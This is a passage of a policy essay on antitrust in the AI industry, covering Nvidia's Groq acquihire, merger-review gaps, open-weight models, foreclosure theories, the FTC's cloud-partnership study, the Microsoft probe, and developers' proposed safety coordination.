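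WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* quotes FTC Commissioner Mark Meador describing some acquihires as "buy and kill", where a company hires people to keep them from its rivals. The Groq deal doesn't fit that description well, since Nvidia had a product within three months. Customers may well benefit from the product, but they have one fewer independent supplier to bargain with.

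### Why acquihires may escape merger review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing a large acquisition, and then to wait while the agencies review it. The basic threshold for 2026 was $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Nvidia paid more than a hundred times that for the Groq deal, but the Act covers only purchases of voting shares, assets and interests in unincorporated businesses. Goodwin's lawyers say that a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers generally falls outside those categories, but that it is unsettled whether the combination can amount to buying assets.

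An FTC regulation lets the agencies disregard any device that companies use to avoid a filing and look at the substance of the deal. The agencies would have to show that the device was meant to avoid a filing, and a company can usually offer another reason for it, such as speed.

The agencies may challenge a merger as unlawful after it closes, even if it fell below the reporting thresholds, but the Congressional Research Service describes such challenges as rare. Ferguson told MLex that completed deals are hard to unwind. Acquihires must be among the hardest to unwind, because a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

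Officials of both parties complained about these deals in 2026. In February, three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, asked the agencies to block or reverse any that violated antitrust law. In March, the agencies sought comments on whether to change the filing rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes deals that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". A day later, the FTC's top antitrust official said that these deals, also called reverse acquihires, appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

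Ferguson blamed the previous administration's hostility to mergers for pushing companies towards such structures. "You don't need to do this anymore," he told MLex in June, promising companies a fair hearing. His explanation may account for the deals of 2024, but it fits Nvidia's Groq deal less well, because Ferguson had been chair for eleven months by then.

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) cautioned that a broader filing rule could bring in a large volume of filings for ordinary business transactions. Many companies license technology or hire a competitor's staff. The agencies also lack a settled form to amend. A federal court in Texas struck down their expanded form in February 2026, and an appeals court has paused the case until the end of the year while the agencies consider new rules (Haynes Boone, 2026).

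No guidance or rule on acquihires appears to have followed by early December. In September, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a report that the Justice Department had begun investigating the Groq deal shortly after its announcement in December 2025, to find out whether Nvidia had structured it to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed". According to the report, the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal.

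A fine for failing to file would hardly deter a company of Nvidia's size. The maximum is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $20 million for a full year. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported net income of $59.7 billion, or about $27 million an hour.

### Open models

A startup that can't afford data, experts and pre-training can build on an open-weight model, whose developer releases the trained parameters for others to run and adapt. In 2023, FTC staff gave the example of image generation, where open models followed proprietary ones and soon overtook them. Staff thought the same might happen with language models if open ones could match the quality of proprietary ones. They also noted that users had removed the safeguards on open image generators to make intimate images of people without their consent.

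Frankle objected to calling such models "open source", because the term confuses access to a model with knowledge of how its developer made it. Anyone could download Llama 2, but Meta had said little about its training data. Access gives a business most of the benefit, because the business controls its own costs and no supplier can change or retire the model it uses.

In July 2024 FTC staff wrote in another post, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, that these models could drive innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice. The agency later took down this and other AI posts.

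Staff had been more guarded in 2023. They warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a company uses openness to attract customers and data, then closes its system once customers depend on it. An AI developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, which limits the tactic, but it can keep the next version to itself, and the old one soon falls behind. Frankle described a similar change in research, where Google, Facebook and OpenAI had largely stopped publishing their advances freely. He attributed this to competition and legal uncertainty, which suggests that a company may become less open without having planned to lock customers in.

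He also doubted that giving away models worth tens of millions of dollars was a sustainable business. Free releases can hurt newcomers, because a startup may spend all its money on a model and then see a much larger company release one for free. Such a release would help a startup that only wants to build an application.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the best closed models on the market. The leading labs also had stronger models that they had not released. The Mercatus paper is therefore wrong that entrants have equal access to the incumbents' technology, but newcomers don't have to accept whatever terms an incumbent offers. A startup selling an assistant for accountants can probably manage with a model that is a few months behind. One that wants to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic on the hardest tasks can't, and some American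 customers may refuse to use a Chinese model.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of a "thriving open-model ecosystem" in the company's August 2026 results. He has an interest in saying so, because anyone who runs an open model still needs chips. Kak said at the summit that this dependence means open developers need the same protection from powerful suppliers as everyone else.

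## How control of an input could shut out rivals

Foreclosure means that a firm denies rivals an input or customers they need, or worsens the terms on which they get them. A startup can also lose without any wrongdoing, because an incumbent has more chips and a cheaper product. When a firm does foreclose rivals, US courts ask whether the conduct harms competition as a whole, usually by leaving customers with higher prices or worse products. In 2023, FTC staff listed several tactics that might do this, but didn't explain what it would take to prove any of them.

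### Bundling and tying

A company bundles when it sells several products as one package. It ties when it won't sell one product unless the customer also buys another. FTC staff had in mind an incumbent that attaches a new AI application to a product customers already rely on. If an office suite comes with an AI assistant, a startup charging $20 a month for its own may fail even if its assistant is somewhat better, because it has to persuade customers that the difference is worth $20 a month.

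To prove unlawful tying, an enforcer generally has to show that the seller has market power in the first product, that the second product is separate, that the seller forced customers to take it, and that the tie affects a substantial amount of trade. Courts have been more cautious about software. In 2001 a federal appeals court refused to treat Microsoft's tying of its browser to Windows as automatically illegal, because adding features to a platform can benefit users. It wanted a lower court to weigh the benefits against the harm. An AI assistant inside a word processor is a similarly hard case because many customers may regard it as a feature, like a spelling checker.

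### Exclusive dealing

An exclusive contract stops a customer or supplier from dealing with the other side's competitors. A cloud provider might require an AI developer to rent computing power only from it, which would deprive other cloud providers of a very large customer. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that exclusive deals often stimulate competition. For example, a provider may be unwilling to build a data centre for one developer without some assurance that the developer will stay.

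An enforcer therefore has to show that the contracts cover enough of the market to keep rivals from competing effectively. Perkins Coie gives the example of *McWane v. FTC*, a 2015 appeals court decision about iron pipe fittings. McWane, the dominant US manufacturer, told distributors that they could lose rebates and supplies if they bought from a new rival. The court upheld the FTC's finding against McWane even though the rival had entered and grown, because the policy had kept the rival from winning enough business to justify its own foundry.

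### Discrimination in access to compute and models

A company that rents out computing power and also sells AI products could serve itself and its partners first, so other developers might wait longer or pay more for chips. FTC staff saw a similar risk with APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. If a startup builds a coding tool on a model whose developer sells a competing tool, the developer can raise the price of access or withhold the model's newest version.

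Refusing to supply rivals is the conduct most directly tied to control of inputs, but it is probably the hardest to challenge in court. Even a monopolist is normally free to choose its customers, as the Supreme Court said in 2004. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, although the ticket had been profitable. A cloud provider that cuts off a paying customer is therefore at greater legal risk than one that never served the customer. The FTC could try using its wider reading of Section 5 instead.

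### When refusing a rival pays

An enforcer also has to explain why a provider would turn away a paying customer. The following calculation is standard economics with invented numbers. Suppose a cloud provider earns a margin of $30 on the computing power that a rival AI developer rents for each of its users. The provider sells a competing AI product, on which it earns $50 per user after paying for its own computing. If it refuses to serve the rival, it loses $30 on every one of the rival's users and gains $50 on each user who switches to its own product. Refusal pays if

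50 × (share who switch) > 30,

so more than 60% of the users have to switch. If the rival can rent from another cloud, hardly any of them will. Other developers may also take their business elsewhere after seeing what happened, a cost that the calculation leaves out.

A chip shortage makes it much cheaper for a provider to refuse a rival. If other customers are waiting to rent the same chips at the same price, the provider loses no revenue by turning the rival away, and it profits even if only a few users switch. The rival will also struggle to find chips elsewhere.

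A provider's stake in another developer can also make it profitable to refuse computing to a rival. Suppose this partner rents its computing from the provider. When one of the refused rival's users moves to the partner, the provider earns the usual $30 on computing plus, say, $10 as its share of the partner's profit. If 30% of the rival's users move to the provider's own product and 40% to the partner, the provider gains an average of $31 per user of the rival and loses the $30 it earned on computing. Without the stake it would gain only $27, so refusal would lose money. The danger is to developers outside the partnership, because a provider has less reason to harm a company it partly owns.

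### Buying rivals and complementary products

An acquisition can also give a firm an incentive to shut out rivals. If a cloud provider buys an AI developer, it starts earning the margin on users who switch to that developer from rivals that have lost access to its cloud. FTC staff said a large firm could buy a critical application and cut off rivals' access to it, or buy complementary applications and bundle them. They also thought incumbents might buy young rivals rather than compete with them.

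In a merger case, the FTC can act on a prediction. If a supplier is merging with a company that competes with its customers, the agency has to show that the merged firm could shut out rivals and would gain from doing so. If a company is buying a startup, the agency needs evidence that the startup would have become a serious competitor, which is hard to find when the startup is two years old. Waiting to challenge a deal is also risky, because the market can change. The FTC accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to neutralise them, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that the agency had not shown Meta still held a monopoly, partly because TikTok had grown so much. The FTC has appealed. Acquihires are harder to detect, although Ferguson told MLex that the agency had become better at spotting them before they close.

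### The case that competition is working

In *Generating Scrutiny*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins objected to the 2023 post, arguing that fast investment and entry suggest companies don't think incumbents' advantages make entry futile. Melissa Holyoak, then a Republican commissioner, described "massive competition" to build the best foundation model in a speech published by the FTC, and listed seven developers. Her point is strong evidence that nobody has already foreclosed the market for models. The investment is weaker evidence, because much of it came from the incumbents. FTC staff counted more than $20 billion in three partnerships with the largest cloud providers, all of which also develop AI models.

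Integration can also lower prices. When a developer rents computing power, the cloud provider adds its $30 margin and the developer adds another. A company that does both jobs doesn't pay the first margin, so it can charge less and still make a profit. An independent developer may lose users as a result, but the users are better off. An enforcer would have to separate this effect from any harm caused by refusing to supply rivals or squeezing them, and the same deal can cause both.

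### What the partnership study found

The FTC's 6(b) study let staff examine contracts and internal documents instead of public comments. The Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent company) to provide their agreements, their reasons for the deals, evidence of influence over business decisions, and senior managers' analyses of the effects on competition. The companies supplied information until September 2024. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), has many passages blacked out to protect confidential information.

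The sums in it come from press reports and company announcements:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff called these investments "circular spending" because much of the investor's money comes back as cloud revenue. The investor's net outlay is then closer to the cost of supplying the computing power. The documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud commitment as linked, although one provider had said publicly that they were separate decisions. One provider listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

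The investors also got a share of the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, the right to be consulted on important decisions or told about them in advance. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own API before offering it on the investor's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers.

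In return, the developers got computing power at discounts sometimes much larger than certain advertised ones. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI hardware for a three-year commitment. FTC staff did not know what other large customers had negotiated privately, so they couldn't say whether the developers got special treatment.

Staff warned that the partnerships might reduce other developers' access to computing power and skilled people, make it harder for the partnered developers to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive information about companies they compete with.

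The report has some evidence on access to chips. One provider wrote in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, which drove "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods but couldn't commit to long contracts. Staff didn't know whether that shortage had continued. But neither document, as published, describes a decision to withhold chips from a rival, and a provider with too few chips would favour customers with long contracts even if it had no AI products of its own.

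On switching between cloud providers, FTC staff noted that OpenAI's public code still showed signs of a move to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the companies' partnership began. Using Amazon's or Google's AI chips can make a developer more dependent on one provider, because each company offers the chips it designs only through its own cloud.

Documents show that at least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI developers would need from data centres. A developer had presumably agreed to share much of this information in exchange for money and chips, but it may have had few alternatives. Executives at one provider also agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a developer. If the provider then drops its own model, customers lose a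 possible competitor even though no company has refused to supply another.

All five commissioners voted to let staff issue the report, according to the FTC, but the two Republicans dissented from its fifth section, on the risks. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and staff had written that the effect on competition was beyond its scope. He advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, though she found the rest of the report valuable. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between such partners restrict free speech in consumer products.

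Ferguson is right that the study couldn't measure harm to competition, because it took no evidence from rival developers or their customers. But his advice to skip the section goes too far, because the internal documents on hoarding and unserved startups appear there and aren't speculation. He also didn't reject the underlying theory. He wrote in the same statement that the FTC must make sure large technology companies don't control AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat.

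Within days of the report, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in exchange for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when a restructuring left it with about 27% of OpenAI. As part of the deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

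OpenAI also signed a $38 billion cloud deal with Amazon that month. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* criticises the muted regulatory response to a deal that binds the most prominent AI startup to a dominant cloud company. But the deal also gave OpenAI an alternative to Microsoft, so the concern that each developer would be tied to one investor's cloud looks weaker than in 2024. The concern that outsiders will be shut out may be stronger, because the two developers have reserved far more capacity and the cloud companies now have stakes in, or huge contracts with, both.

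### The Microsoft investigation

The FTC has come closest to testing these theories in its investigation of Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened the investigation after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. Microsoft then confirmed that it had received a civil investigative demand, which a spokesperson called "broad, wide ranging", according to ProPublica's *FTC launches probe of Microsoft over bundling*. Most other details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

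By their account, the demand went back as far as 2016 and covered the cost of training models and Microsoft's difficulty finding enough computing power for its customers. Most of the questions were about software licences. About a third were about AI and reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, much like the provider that didn't want to "double-spend". The 6(b) report doesn't name that provider.

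The investigation continued after the change of administration. Bloomberg (2025) reported in March 2025 that FTC staff under Ferguson were still meeting with companies. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors had received demands from the FTC in recent weeks. The FTC wanted evidence that Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on other companies' clouds, a complaint it had already heard in its cloud inquiry. It also asked about Microsoft's bundling of AI and security software into Windows and Office.

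Microsoft can answer some of these concerns. It has loosened some licensing rules and settled with a group of European cloud providers. It says some of its products don't work fully on other clouds because the underlying technology differs. A series of damaging hacks has also given it a reason to build more security into its main products.

John Lopatka, who teaches antitrust law at Penn State and co-wrote a book on the 1990s case against Microsoft, told ProPublica that the company's recent conduct "does echo" that case. The closest similarity is in bundling, so if the FTC sued, it might rely less on Microsoft's control of chips or data than on the popularity of Windows and Office, which are not inputs to AI models.

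The latest details come from Network World (2026), which drew on Feiner's *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* in The Verge. It reported at the start of June 2026 that the FTC was still gathering information on licences, business agreements, bundling and how well Microsoft's products work with others. No complaint against Microsoft appears to have followed by early December, and such investigations often end without one.

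### Agreements between developers

The 2023 post dealt with harm by one powerful firm and left out agreements between competitors, which came under debate in September 2026 when Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown. His argument depends on the fact that a developer that slows down alone may fall behind the others. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", as Godoy reported. A lawsuit soon alleged that four developers had already made an illegal agreement to slow down, harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*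 (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as prompt letters from the agencies on whether they would challenge a specific plan. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers unsuccessfully defended a ban on competitive bidding as necessary for public safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives developers several ways to work together on safety. Sharing test methods or reports of dangerous behaviour should be fairly easy to defend, since it needn't limit what anyone sells. A joint delay in releasing better models is much riskier, because it directly restricts competition, which the 1978 decision makes hard to excuse on safety grounds.
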